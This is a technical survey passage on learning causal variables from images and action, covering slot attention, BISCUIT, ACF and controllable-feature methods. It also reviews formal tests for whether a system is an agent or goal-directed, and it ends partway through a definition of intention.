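Locatello and colleagues scored the result with the adjusted Rand index, which compares the learned grouping of pixels with the true one. A perfect match scores 100%, and a random grouping scores about zero. Slot attention scored 98.8% on rendered scenes of simple solids, 91.3% on flat coloured shapes and 99.5% on Tetris-like blocks, where they excluded one outlying run. An ordinary network in place of slot attention scored 60.4%, 60.3% and 25.1% on the same three datasets. These scores ignore background pixels, so they don't measure how well the slots separate objects from the background. The images contain plain shapes on simple backgrounds,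 so a region that looks like one object almost always is one.

### Why interchangeable slots break the theorems

Locatello and colleagues prove that shuffling the starting slots shuffles the final slots in the same way and changes nothing else. This is useful because any slot can hold any object, and one can add slots for a more crowded scene. It also conflicts with the usual identifiability theorems, which represent a scene as a list of numbers in a fixed order and assume that a frame determines the list.

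If two identical cups are on the table, 10 and 40 centimetres from its edge, the lists (10, 40) and (40, 10) produce the same frame, so no encoder can recover which list the simulator used. The decoder is no longer invertible, so a theorem that assumes invertibility doesn't apply.

The theorems allow the variables to be recovered in any order, but that order must be the same across the whole data set, and slots can swap from frame to frame. Suppose the two cups' positions are independent, with the same average and variance, and an encoder recovers both without error but lists them in a random order each time. Each output then has a correlation of 0.5 with each cup's position, so the encoder's mean correlation coefficient is only 0.5.

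Listing the cups from left to right would give each frame only one possible list, but the two variables would swap cups whenever one cup passed the other. A variable for the colour or owner of "the left cup" would then change abruptly, even though nothing in the scene had. When Locatello and colleagues train slots to predict labelled properties, they instead search for the best pairing of slots and objects in each image.

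In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) prove that a learner can identify objects without labels or interventions, under two assumptions about how images arise. The first, compositionality, means roughly that each pixel depends on only one object. The second, irreducibility, means that an object's pixels don't split into two groups that depend on separate information. Under these assumptions, a model that is invertible and compositional recovers each object's description in its own slot, even if the objects are statistically dependent, as tables and chairs are.

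The glued cup and saucer count as one object under this theorem, because one position determines the pixels of both. If the glue fails, they count as two objects, because the pixels of each depend on its own position. The theorem is therefore closer to the test of moving as one than to the test of looking like one. Lamps and shadows violate compositionality, because a pixel in the cup's shadow depends on the table, the cup and the lamp.

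The theorem doesn't guarantee that the properties within a slot are separated, so one slot might mix a cup's colour with its position. *Object-centric architectures enable efficient causal representation learning* (2023) addresses this by combining slots with the causal methods from the previous section. The slots separate the objects, and changes to a few properties at a time help separate colour from position. All slots share one format, so what the learner finds out about one cup's colour should carry over to the next cup, and the learner should need fewer changes.

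Brady and colleagues also measured how compositional and invertible some existing object-finding models were, and these measurements closely matched how well the models identified objects. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, add conditions under which such a model also handles new combinations of familiar objects. The decoder must have a suitable structure, and training must keep the encoder and decoder consistent. Wiedemer and colleagues tested this on synthetic images.

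### Object discovery up to 2026

Photographs are harder to handle than images of rendered solids, because a network that has to reconstruct every pixel uses much of its capacity on details such as wood grain and reflections. *QASA* (2026), a paper on adapting the number of slots, describes how later systems dealt with this. Instead of pixels, DINOSAUR reconstructs the features that a large pretrained network computes from the image, which works better on real images. Other systems use more powerful decoders, including ones based on diffusion, the technique behind many image generators.

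Video gives models more information for separating objects. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes SAVi, which trains slots to predict optical flow (how each patch of the image moves), and its successor SAVi++, which predicts depth. STEVE works on real-world video. Predicting motion favours slots whose contents move together, so a patterned cup is less likely to be split between two slots.

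*ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (Tian, Yang et al., 2025) finds that slot methods still contain little high-level semantic information, which makes them overly sensitive to low-level features. It also points out that current methods can't fine-tune the encoder, because its features must stay stable while the slots learn to reconstruct them.

Large segmentation models offer another way to find objects, and there is a good argument that they have overtaken slot methods if the aim is to get outlines. They learn from huge collections of images with outlined regions and can trace the objects in most photographs. A system could cut out each region and encode it separately, without competition between slots.

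However, an outline only shows what looks like one thing. A segmentation model can trace the shadow and the moon as well as the cup. It can also trace the cup's handle, the whole cup, or the cup and saucer together, and the picture alone doesn't determine which of these is the right variable. The outlines used in training partly settle this, but people drew or checked many of them. A robot that has to move the cup can learn more from what happens when it pushes.

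### Training each feature with its own policy

Emmanuel Bengio, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Independently Controllable Features*, a group that included Yoshua Bengio, proposed learning variables by finding out what an agent can control. Their method trains each feature together with its own policy, a rule for choosing actions. The policy should change that feature and as little else as possible. They measure this with the selectivity of feature k when the agent takes action a in state s:

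sel(s, a, k) = E[ |fₖ(s′) − fₖ(s)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(s′) − fⱼ(s)| ].

Here s′ is the state after the action, fₖ is the encoder's k-th output, the sum runs over all features, and E averages over the possible outcomes. If an action changes three features by 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the first has a selectivity of 0.9. If the changes are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, its selectivity is 0.4.

In the dimmer example, an action that moves only the cup changes z₂ but not z₁, so z₂ has a selectivity of 1. The same action changes the mixtures u and v by equal amounts, so each has a selectivity of 0.5.

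Training minimizes

½‖s − g(f(s))‖² − λ Σₖ Σₐ πₖ(a | s) log sel(s, a, k),

averaged over states. The first term is the error when the decoder g redraws the frame from the features. In the second, πₖ(a | s) is the probability that policy k chooses action a, and λ sets the importance of selectivity. For each sampled state, the method does the following:

1. It adjusts the encoder and decoder to redraw the frame more accurately.
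2. For each feature, it adjusts the encoder so that the actions its policy prefers change that feature more selectively.
3. It adjusts the policy to prefer actions with higher selectivity, which serves as the reward.

No outside reward is involved, and nobody tells the learner which action affects what.

Selectivity discourages a separate feature for the shadow. If one feature tracks the cup and another tracks its shadow, sliding the cup changes both, and each scores about 0.5. If the encoder has no shadow feature and the decoder computes the shadow from the cup and the lamp, the cup feature can score 1.

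The same preference is a problem when one variable affects another. Pushing the first domino in a row of ten knocks over the other nine. If all ten features change equally, the first has a selectivity of 0.1, even though it is a good causal variable. Brehmer and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for noise encodings that change one at a time, whereas selectivity compares the features themselves. A short enough time step can help, because the agent then sees the first domino tip before it hits the second.

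### Experiments in small grid worlds

In the first experiment, the agent sees a small square and can move it up, down, left or right. *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), a longer paper by an overlapping group, gives the image size as 12 × 12 pixels. The network had four features and used a version of selectivity that rewards only increases. Two features learned to track the square's vertical position and two its horizontal position, with one feature for each direction. An ordinary autoencoder reconstructed the square just as well, but its features did not separate the two coordinates. The method still worked when up to half of the actions failed or were replaced by random ones.

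A second test had eight actions, including a diagonal move, colour changes and two identical "move down" actions. Each policy converged to a single action, except the policy for moving down, which could use either of the identical ones.

In a third test, the world contained two handwritten digits, and eight actions moved one or the other. This time the researchers trained the features with selectivity alone, without also training the network to redraw the image. The features still recovered the digits' four coordinates almost linearly, though training took longer.

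These methods need a fixed list of features, which works poorly when a room may contain one cup or six. The papers compare this to the binding problem in cognitive science, which is how to represent a red circle and a blue square without confusing them with a red square and a blue circle. A detector for each colour and each shape isn't enough, because the same four detectors respond to both scenes. One answer is to use slots, each of which groups the properties of one object, but the grid-world experiments did not use them.

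The researchers instead replaced the numbered features with a vector φ that describes an intended change, such as "the light in this room". Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*, define the selectivity of such a change as

S(h, φ) = E[ log( A(h′, h, φ) / E_φ′[A(h′, h, φ′)] ) ],

where h and h′ are the encoder's outputs before and after the policy acts, and A scores how well the difference between them matches φ. The denominator is the average score of other changes the agent might have intended. The value is high when the outcome fits the intended change much better than the alternatives. They also prove that its average is a lower bound on the mutual information between φ and the outcome, so raising it favours changes that someone could recognize from their results.

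In MazeBase, a set of simple two-dimensional games, the agent could move in four directions and also had a duplicate "up" action and a combined "down and left" action. The learned changes formed four clusters, one per direction. Both "up" actions fell into the same cluster, and the combined action formed no separate cluster because the existing changes already explained it.

Longer policies were less successful. Thomas and colleagues trained policies that lasted three steps and could predict where some of them would lead, but the generator often produced only a few of the possible changes. They call the learning algorithm unstable and suggest that the independence requirement may be too strict. The experiments support the principle in worlds with few actions, where most actions already change one coordinate.

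### Hidden switches in BISCUIT

Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2023) developed BISCUIT, a method that can handle more complicated scenes. CITRIS, their earlier method for video, needs labels for which variables somebody has changed. BISCUIT needs only a record of what the agent did, such as the position of a robot arm or the place where a user clicked. It assumes that each variable follows its ordinary mechanism when the agent leaves it alone and a second mechanism when the agent interacts with it, with a hidden binary variable determining which one applies.

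Suppose touching either of two variables raises that variable's average from 0 to 1. Their mixtures are u and v, as before.

| What the agent touches | Average of z₁ | Average of z₂ | Average of u | Average of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The first | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| The second | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

A two-way switch can produce at most two averages for a variable. Each real variable has two, but each mixture has three, so no two-way switch can explain the mixtures.

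The theorem requires distinct interaction patterns, meaning that one variable's switch must never determine another's from any given earlier state. The effects of interactions must also vary enough with either the variable's own value or the earlier state.

Four actions are enough for up to seven variables. Each variable's pattern can be written as four binary digits, with a 1 for each action that touches the variable. Of the 16 patterns, 0000 and 1111 are useless because they never vary. The other 14 form seven pairs of opposites, such as 0011 and 1100, and only one pattern from each pair can be used, since each determines the other. In general, K variables need ⌊log₂ K⌋ + 2 actions if the patterns don't depend on the state. Six variables therefore need 4 actions, while an earlier method for a similar setting needed 13.

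For each variable, BISCUIT uses one small network to compute the variable's switch from the action and the previous state, and another to predict the variable's next value from that switch and the previous state. During training, the switch can take values between its two settings, but the method gradually forces it towards one or the other.

Lippe and colleagues tested BISCUIT in three simulated environments. The simplest had six or nine hidden variables and a robot arm that touched coloured tiles. BISCUIT found the variables even with the minimum of four or five sets of interactions. Its learned switches matched the true ones with an F1 score of 98%. F1 accounts for both missed and false detections, and 100% is perfect.

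The other two environments contained realistic objects. The first score in each cell is the average R² between the learned variables and their corresponding true variables (ideally 1), and the second measures leakage into other variables (ideally 0).

| Method | CausalWorld (robot hand and cube) | iTHOR (kitchen) |
|---|---|---|
| BISCUIT | 0.97 / 0.01 | 0.96 / 0.15 |
| Range of three earlier methods | 0.28–0.32 / 0.00 | 0.48–0.63 / 0.35–0.45 |

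The kitchen had 18 variables, including whether the microwave was on and where the plate was. After training, BISCUIT could combine parts of two scenes. For example, it generated an image of a raw egg in a pan on a burning stove, which never occurs in this simulator because an egg in the pan cooks as soon as the stove is turned on.

It also learned where in the image a click would change each variable, and the region for the plate moved with the plate. Such a region roughly maps an affordance, psychologist James Gibson's term for something an environment lets a particular creature do. A cup affords lifting to someone with hands. Affordances also depend on the situation, since an agent already holding the egg can't pick up the plate in this kitchen.

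BISCUIT's results are good, but some of the evaluation depends on grouping variables. BISCUIT did not separate the plate and the egg well, probably because they can't overlap and the agent can hold only one at a time. In the robot-hand environment, the cube's position, rotation and speed always responded to the same touches, so Lippe and colleagues scored them as a single variable.

### Comparing an action with doing nothing

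Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, assume that the agent can also wait and watch. In their example, a desk lamp has one switch for power and another for the colour of the light, and it may occasionally flicker or change colour by itself. Comparing what happens after pressing the power switch with what happens after doing nothing isolates the power, and the same comparison for the other switch isolates the colour.

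Their method, action-controllable factorization (ACF), uses the ratio

T(x′ | x, a) / T(x′ | x, a₀),

where T is the probability density of the next frame x′ given the current frame x. The action is a in the numerator and doing nothing, a₀, in the denominator. As with the experimenter's two sets of frames, whatever stays the same cancels, so the ratio depends only on the variable the action affects. Here, however, the learner produces both sets itself. ACF trains classifiers to tell the outcomes of different actions apart and builds them from one term per learned variable.

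Under the theorem behind ACF, the learner recovers every independently controllable variable, up to order and rescaling, if each variable responds to some action and the learned solution is sparse. A solution is sparse if, for each action, the difference between acting and waiting appears in at most one learned variable. The proof doesn't guarantee that training finds a sparse solution, but Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues conjecture that competition between classifiers encourages one.

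On images from three small games, ACF separated the variables better overall than three other methods, but its scores are modest on DoorKey, the hardest game, where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door. The average R² between learned and true variables was 0.57, with leakage of 0.25. Without the comparison between acting and waiting, the average R² was 0.51, a difference no larger than the spread between runs. Removing the part that predicts the next state reduced it to 0.20. So the abstract's statement that ACF "recovers the ground-truth controllable factors" is too strong for this game, though the average appears to include the door's position, which no action can change.

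### When people supply the variables

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, use interventions for another purpose. People have already chosen and named the variables, such as the tilt of each domino, and labels teach the encoder to read them. The unknowns are how the variables affect each other and how far the encoder's readings are off. The method works in five steps:

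1. Train the encoder and decoder on labelled images, then freeze them.
2. Set each variable in turn to known values and fit a correction for its readings. If a domino stands at 20° and the encoder reads 17°, the correction turns 17 into 20.
3. Use ordinary images to work out which variables are linked, although this may leave the direction of some arrows open.
4. Set more variables, starting with those that have the most undirected links. If setting A changes B but setting B doesn't change A, the arrow runs from A to B.
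5. Fit a rule for each variable given its causes, and use these rules to predict the effects of new interventions.

In a controlled domino test with three random seeds, interventions recovered the true graph with 1,800 or 3,600 records. The same number of extra passive observations left six links without a direction. Choosing the most informative variable to intervene on did not reduce the number of records needed compared with taking the variables in turn.

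The method produced the most accurate graph in six of eight test settings, with structural Hamming distances from 0 to 9. In the other two, which involved balances and gears, the method of Brehmer and colleagues made fewer errors (4 against 6, and 5 against 7).

Ding and colleagues also tried replacing the correction in step 2 with further training of part of the encoder and the decoder. The readings became slightly more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.0114 rather than 0.0129, but the errors in predicting how an intervention would affect other variables were about two to three times as large. Reading the variables accurately is therefore not enough to predict the effects of actions.

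Ding and colleagues also report much smaller prediction errors than those of two older systems. These gaps are hard to interpret because the scores exclude questions a system failed to answer, so the systems may have been scored on different questions. The training code and data are also private.

This design leaves out the most ambitious part of Bengio's hypothesis. The learner acts to measure variables and find the causal arrows between them, but it doesn't have to discover that dominoes are the right things to measure.

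### Bodies, skills and things that move together

An obvious objection to defining variables by control is that the variables then depend on the learner's body. If an agent can move a square on a grid only diagonally, either up and to the right or down and to the right, each action changes both the horizontal and the vertical position. It changes only one of the two diagonal coordinates, so selectivity favours those. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues give a similar case from their games. An agent that can step in any of four directions needs two variables for its position, but one that has to turn before moving forwards needs a third for its orientation.

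This isn't necessarily a fault, since diagonal coordinates are more convenient for an agent that moves diagonally. But as with Spirtes's particles on a tray, the best variables then depend on which agent is acting, so two robots with different grippers may be unable to share what they learn.

Which objects an agent can tell apart also depends on its skill. A baby that can only bat at a cup moves the cup and saucer together, while an adult can lift the cup out. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues suggest that better control could refine the variables. The unstable three-step policies show that this is difficult, because an agent must learn a skill before it can discover the variable that would have made the skill easier to learn.

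Objects that move together raise a different problem. For the glued cup and saucer, a single variable is correct as long as the glue holds. In the taxi game that Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues used, a passenger changes position only when the taxi carries them, but the taxi can also drive empty. ACF separated the two positions better than the other methods did, though perfect separation isn't possible by the study's measure because the true positions are dependent. BISCUIT's condition on interaction patterns fails for the two positions while the passenger is on board, since every move then changes both. A learner has to use the difference between trips with and without a passenger.

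### Causes out of reach

A learner that relies on control can also miss variables it can't change. In DoorKey, the door's position is fixed at the start of each round. The agent has to see where the door is to open it, yet ACF did not give the door's vertical position its own variable. One competing method partly did, because it looked for sparse links between variables as well as effects of actions.

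ACF can still use information about the door. Its training preserves whatever helps predict the effects of actions, but may leave information about the door mixed with information about other things. This mixed representation may be enough to open the door in familiar rooms, but it is less useful for explaining why an attempt failed or for adapting when only the door has moved.

The moon is a more serious case because a harbour master can't move it but needs to know its position to predict the tides. It affects the water and not the other way round, so it belongs in a causal model of the harbour even though it fails the test of control. We would have to find such variables with passive methods or records of natural changes, so control can only be part of the solution.

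Other people are also largely outside an agent's control. *Independently Controllable Factors* acknowledges that its features can't account for the influence of other agents, and a robot at the table has no action that directly sets what the person opposite wants.

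## Agents

A robot sitting across a table from a person has to infer from behaviour that the person wants anything. A single image isn't enough, since a person and a shop-window dummy may look the same. Evidence for a variable such as "there is an agent here" has to come from how something behaves over time, or from how it would behave if circumstances changed. Exact definitions of an agent differ on which of these matters, so they disagree about whether simple things such as a rock or a thermostat are agents.

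### Whether a goal predicts better than a rule

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two strategies for predicting what a system will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the system is made of. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent and predicts that it will act to satisfy its desires, given its beliefs. People find the physical stance more useful for planets and the intentional stance more useful for animals.

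Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. A "device" model predicts outputs directly from inputs, while an "agent" model predicts them from a goal. If both kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where each M is the probability that models of that kind gave to the observed behaviour, averaged over the models.

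Suppose a stick pokes out from behind a box and swings left or right once per trial, with a cup on one side of it. In the two agent models, somebody steers the stick, either always towards the cup or always away from it. In the two device models, a spring pushes it, either always left or always right. Each model allows for 10% errors, and the two models of each kind are equally likely.

| Observations so far | M_agent | M_device | P(agent) |
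|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on the right, stick swings right, three times | 0.365 | 0.365 | 50% |
| Cup moved to the left, stick swings left | 0.328 | 0.037 | 90% |
| Cup still on the left, stick swings left again | 0.295 | 0.004 | 99% |

A spring and a person would do the same thing in the first three trials, so only moving the cup distinguishes them. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) describes a test for people and AI models that uses this contrast. In one set of videos, a girl or a dog goes to one of two objects. In another, a pendulum pushes a ball, which stops near one of them. The viewer then predicts what happens next. In the first set, the girl's or dog's goal may now be in a new place.

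But the device models in the stick example were too simple. Suppose there are two more, a sensor that swings the stick towards the cup and one that swings it away, and all four are equally likely. After the same five trials, the probability of an agent is only 66%, and more trials of the same kind can't raise it above two thirds. A sensor model predicts the trials as well as an agent model does, so the agent models have only a small advantage, which comes from there being fewer of them.

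A thermostat can be described by its reactions ("heat when it is cold") or by a goal ("keep the room near 20 degrees"). The two descriptions are about equally simple, so neither is clearly better. A chess program is easier to describe by its goal, because "it tries to win" is short, while a list of its reactions to every position would be enormous. Orseau and colleagues make this point with the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo. The network merely reacts to the board, but a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary weights. The physical stance suits a falling stone better, because a wish to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola.

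The calculation was tested in a grid world with four coloured balloons. The device models could react to the cell ahead and the last move, which allows about 10¹⁴ fixed rules, while the agent models had only four goals. When the system ran in circles for 25 steps, the device models explained its path hundreds of millions of times better. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent models explained its path about 900 times better. The agent models also did better when the system took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. A system that switched goals halfway counted as an agent only if the agent models allowed for a change of goal.

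After 100 random steps, the calculation gave a 92% probability of a device, but neither kind of model explained the path well, so "device" here means only the better of two explanations. The answer also depends on how one measures complexity. A sufficiently general device model can contain a planner, so describing an agent as a device never has to take more than a fixed number of extra bits. Penalizing computation time counts against such device models, but it can also make everything look like an agent unless one handicaps the agent models.

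Other formal versions of the intentional stance address slightly different questions. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's dynamics are consistent with beliefs and a goal, but not whether that interpretation predicts the system's behaviour better than a physical description does. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, attribute states that combine belief and desire to any process with inputs and outputs.

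### Whether behaviour would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. They argue against definitions that consider only what a system actually does, using the example of a rock that happens to fit a pipe and blocks the water as well as any plumber could. If the pipe were wider, a plumber would fetch a bigger rock, but the original rock would stay the same.

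In the paper's main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its final position (X) matches its choice with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left 30%. If somebody changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these percentages swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left.

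Kenton and colleagues represent such changes by pairing every ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which sets the rule that produces it. The mechanism variable for X sets how slippery the ice is, the one for U sets where the cheese tends to be, and the one for D is the mouse's decision rule. Repeating the game distinguishes the two kinds of variable. Moving the cheese in a single round, after the mouse has finished learning, intervenes on an ordinary variable, whereas moving it in every round intervenes on a mechanism and gives the mouse time to adapt.

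The discovery algorithm takes the results of interventions on all these variables and proceeds as follows:

1. For each pair of variables, hold all the others fixed and vary one of the pair. If the other responds, draw an arrow to it.
2. Take each arrow that runs from one mechanism to another, such as from the cheese's usual place to the mouse's decision rule. Cut the ordinary variable at the arrow's start off from everything it affects, and keep the arrow as a candidate only if the response remains. The arrow from the ice to the decision rule fails here, because a mouse whose position no longer affects its chance of cheese has no reason to care about ice.
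3. Cut the variable at the arrow's end off from everything it affects. If its mechanism still responds, discard the arrow, because the response wasn't for the sake of any effect.
4. Call the arrows that pass both tests terminal. A terminal arrow starts at a utility and ends at a decision.
5. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.

In the mouse example, only the arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the decision rule is terminal, so the algorithm labels U a utility and D a decision.

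Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds every decision, every utility and the right number of agents, under five assumptions. Each agent's decisions and utilities must form one connected group, separate from those of other agents. Agents must choose optimally after every intervention and break ties in a fixed way. Only decisions may have mechanisms that respond in the terminal sense. The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. The optimality assumption is unrealistic for people. The algorithm can still find a decision if the agent's policy changes at all in response to the interventions, but it may then also label some non-decision variables as decisions.

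### What the thermostat case turns on

Suppose somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat keeps switching it on as the room gets colder, so by the causal definition the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they generally don't count a trained AI policy that no longer learns as an agent, but they do count the training process that produced it.

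These verdicts don't conflict, because one concerns the thermostat alone and the other includes the engineers who can redesign it. However, including the creation process makes the category very broad. If a plumber had chosen the rock in the pipe for its size, the rock would also be part of an agent, even though the plumber does all the adapting. A thermostat would qualify by itself if it detected over a week that "on" made the room colder and reversed its signal.

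Failing to adapt is weaker evidence than adapting, because a person who hasn't heard about the rewiring will also keep turning up the heat. The experimenter has to make sure the system could have learned about the change, which is easy with a person who understands speech and harder with an unfamiliar machine.

The definition also implies a limit on the earlier methods that assume independent mechanisms. By this definition, every agent violates that assumption because its decision rule responds to other mechanisms, as with the person who learned to find the cup in the dark. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such methods apply only where no agents help generate the data. Otherwise, a learner that looks for sparse changes could mistake an agent's adaptation for a separate event.

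### How goal-directed something is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision D,

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(D | observations) − log(1/number of options)].

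The policy π_β chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), and E is the average over the system's actual behavior. A β of zero gives random choices, and a large β gives nearly perfect ones. Maximizing over β therefore makes the score useful for detecting clumsy agents as well as skilled ones.

Suppose a mouse smells whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and its average log-probability is −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores the maximum, 0.69, but so does one that always avoids it, because β can be negative. The score is zero for anything the system can't influence, so a harbour master scores zero for the moon's position, however closely his work follows it.

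The method's first tests used CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid in which the agent has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. As the share of random moves rose from 10% to 50%, the score for the environment's own reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20, and the score for the best-fitting goal found by a neural network fell from 26.1 to 2.9. With optimal policies, widening the goal from one square to three reduced the score for the environment's own reward from 37.8 to 16.8, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

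Widening the target barely changed the score for the best-fitting goal (34.3 with one square, 33.6 with three). The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour suited the narrower goal of reaching just those. It is hard to tell whether a system is directed at one goal or at a more specific one, which *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) calls the demarcation problem. This problem also affects methods that look for goals in a network's internal activations.

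Scores from different tasks are hard to compare because longer tasks offer more evidence. If a chess program makes 40 moves with 30 options each, its maximum score is 40 × log 30, or about 136. A thermostat could reach the same score with about 200 correct decisions to switch on or off. The rock scores 0.69 for blocking the water if the model treats "right size" and "wrong size" as its options. If wide and narrow pipes are equally common and the rock fits only half of them, its score falls to zero. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the underlying weakness that MEG measures behaviour only under the conditions sampled, and suggest applying it to data from interventions.

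The table compares the three answers. The chess program in it plays by a fixed policy and no longer learns.

| | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock in a pipe | Unclear from one pipe | Not an agent | 0.69 in one pipe, 0 across two widths |
| Thermostat | Borderline | Not an agent, unless one includes its designers | High for room temperature |
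| Chess program | Agent | Not an agent, unless one includes its training or design | High for winning |
| Person | Usually an agent | Agent | High for goals the person pursues |
| Input needed | A chosen system, its inputs and outputs, and possible goals | Named variables and interventions on their mechanisms | Named variables and the ability to run other policies |

The disagreement about the chess program is the most important. Its moves are easiest to predict from a goal, but if the rules changed so that checkmate lost the game, it would keep giving checkmate. A program that searched ahead using an editable rulebook would adapt once someone edited the rules, so the causal definition could count it as an agent.

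MacDermott and colleagues also object that the result of the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* depends on how variables are labelled. A causal model of the same mouse can include separate mechanism variables or leave them out, and the algorithm finds an agent only if they are included.

### Finding agents in raw data

None of these definitions is enough on its own to identify agents from pixels. The causal algorithm needs an experimenter who already has variables such as "position" and "cheese" and can change the rules that link them. A camera provides neither the variables nor a way to change the rules, so an encoder would have to find the variables before anyone could test which of them are decisions. Even the predictive approach assumes that somebody has already separated the system from its surroundings.

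Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, try to detect an agent from observation alone. Their system starts with a network that has learned to play one game and uses it as a rough model of agents. For each observation, it estimates how an agent would see the scene, what each action would lead to and how much the agent would value each result. It then predicts the next state by averaging over the actions, giving more weight to those whose results the agent would value more. Training improves these predictions while penalizing indecision and large departures from the original network.

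In the experiment, an expert walked to a corner of a 15 × 15 grid while a decoy moved at random. The system had previously learned only to collect food, but after watching, it could imitate the expert. Across five runs, it did far better than a random walk after 35 episodes and came close to the expert's performance. Kuhn and colleagues infer that it had implicitly identified which of the two was the agent. However, the observations were grids of positions rather than camera images, and a random walk is an easy decoy. A ball rolling steadily into the corner would be harder to distinguish from an agent, because its path would also look purposeful.

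In the thesis *Learning to See Agents with Deep Variational Inference*, Muppidi addresses raw visual data more directly. Muppidi notes that existing models of how people perceive agents use simplified symbolic inputs, and proposes a training objective for explaining what happens in a scene by inferring hidden actions.

The forum post *unsupervised agent discovery* argues that a search for unfamiliar agents shouldn't begin with a list of likely candidates, because agency may be distributed or may not fit a physical body. It discusses a proposal to look for a Markov blanket, a set of boundary variables whose values, once known, make the inside and outside of a system independent. This could help pick out a system, but a rock can have a Markov blanket too, so a further test would be needed to tell whether the system is an agent.

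### Tools, firms and swarms

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm's labels depend on which variables the model contains. If the model omits a decision, the algorithm may treat whatever that decision directly affects as the decision. Suppose a person uses a mechanical grabber to pull a cup closer. If somebody reverses the handle, so that squeezing opens the jaws, only the person adapts, so the causal test identifies the hand's movement as the decision. But if the model includes the jaws and leaves out the hand, the algorithm labels the jaws' movement as the decision.

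A firm counts as an agent if it would set a different price when customers became more sensitive to price. Its employees are agents too. The algorithm merges agents that share a utility, so it would find one agent in a firm whose staff all cared only about profit, but might find two in a firm with two departments that had different bonuses. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar case inside a learning system, where an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates their value. A detailed model with two agents and a coarser model with one are both accurate.

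A swarm can adapt even if its members follow fixed rules. For example, ants might always take the path with the strongest scent. More ants complete the shorter route in a given time, so its scent builds up faster. If somebody lengthens that route and the old scent fades, the colony can switch to the other route. The causal test could then detect an agent in a model of the colony's traffic but not in a model of a single ant's rule.

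*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) concludes from such cases that whether a system has agency always depends on a frame of reference, which includes where one draws the system's boundary and which causal variables one chooses. It calls these choices arbitrary, which is too strong, because some choices are better for predicting particular interventions. The colony model helps predict what happens when a route is blocked, and the single-ant model helps predict what one ant does when somebody wipes away the scent in front of it. As with total cholesterol, a question of fact remains after the variables and interventions are chosen, in this case whether the colony or the ant adapts.

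## Intentions

A robot that has identified the person across the table as an agent still doesn't know what the person wants. In the table model, W is 1 when the person wants the cup, but "wants" can mean several things. Suppose the person slides the cup closer to drink from it, knowing that this will scratch the table.

- A desire is a preference for some state of affairs. The person may desire both a drink and a nap, and act on only one of these.
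- A goal is an outcome that guides a whole course of action, in this case having a drink.
- An intention is an outcome for whose sake an agent performs a particular act. It can be a means to something else, like bringing the cup within reach.
- A prediction is an expectation about what will happen, whether or not the person can influence it, such as that it will be dark by six.
- A foreseen side effect is a predicted result of the person's own act that is no part of the reason for it. Here that is the scratch.

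*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines only the intention with which somebody acts, as distinct from plans for the future. If a person moves a cup and leaves a scratch, a camera records both, so footage of that one act doesn't show which of them the person intended. Bengio's work uses "intention" more loosely, sometimes for a future action and sometimes for a rule that chooses actions given a goal.

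### Would the agent still bother?

Ward and colleagues build on the definition of intention in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). Both definitions use a thought experiment in which the outcome is certain to happen whatever the agent does. If the agent would then have no reason to prefer the act, it intended the outcome.

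In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, the agent has beliefs about what each act would cause and a utility for each complete result. The agent intends to affect a set of variables O by doing a if some set O′ that includes O meets two conditions:

1. Expected utility of a ≤ expected utility of a′ with O′ fixed at the values a would give it, for at least one alternative a′ from a chosen reference set.
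2. No smaller part of O′ meets condition 1.
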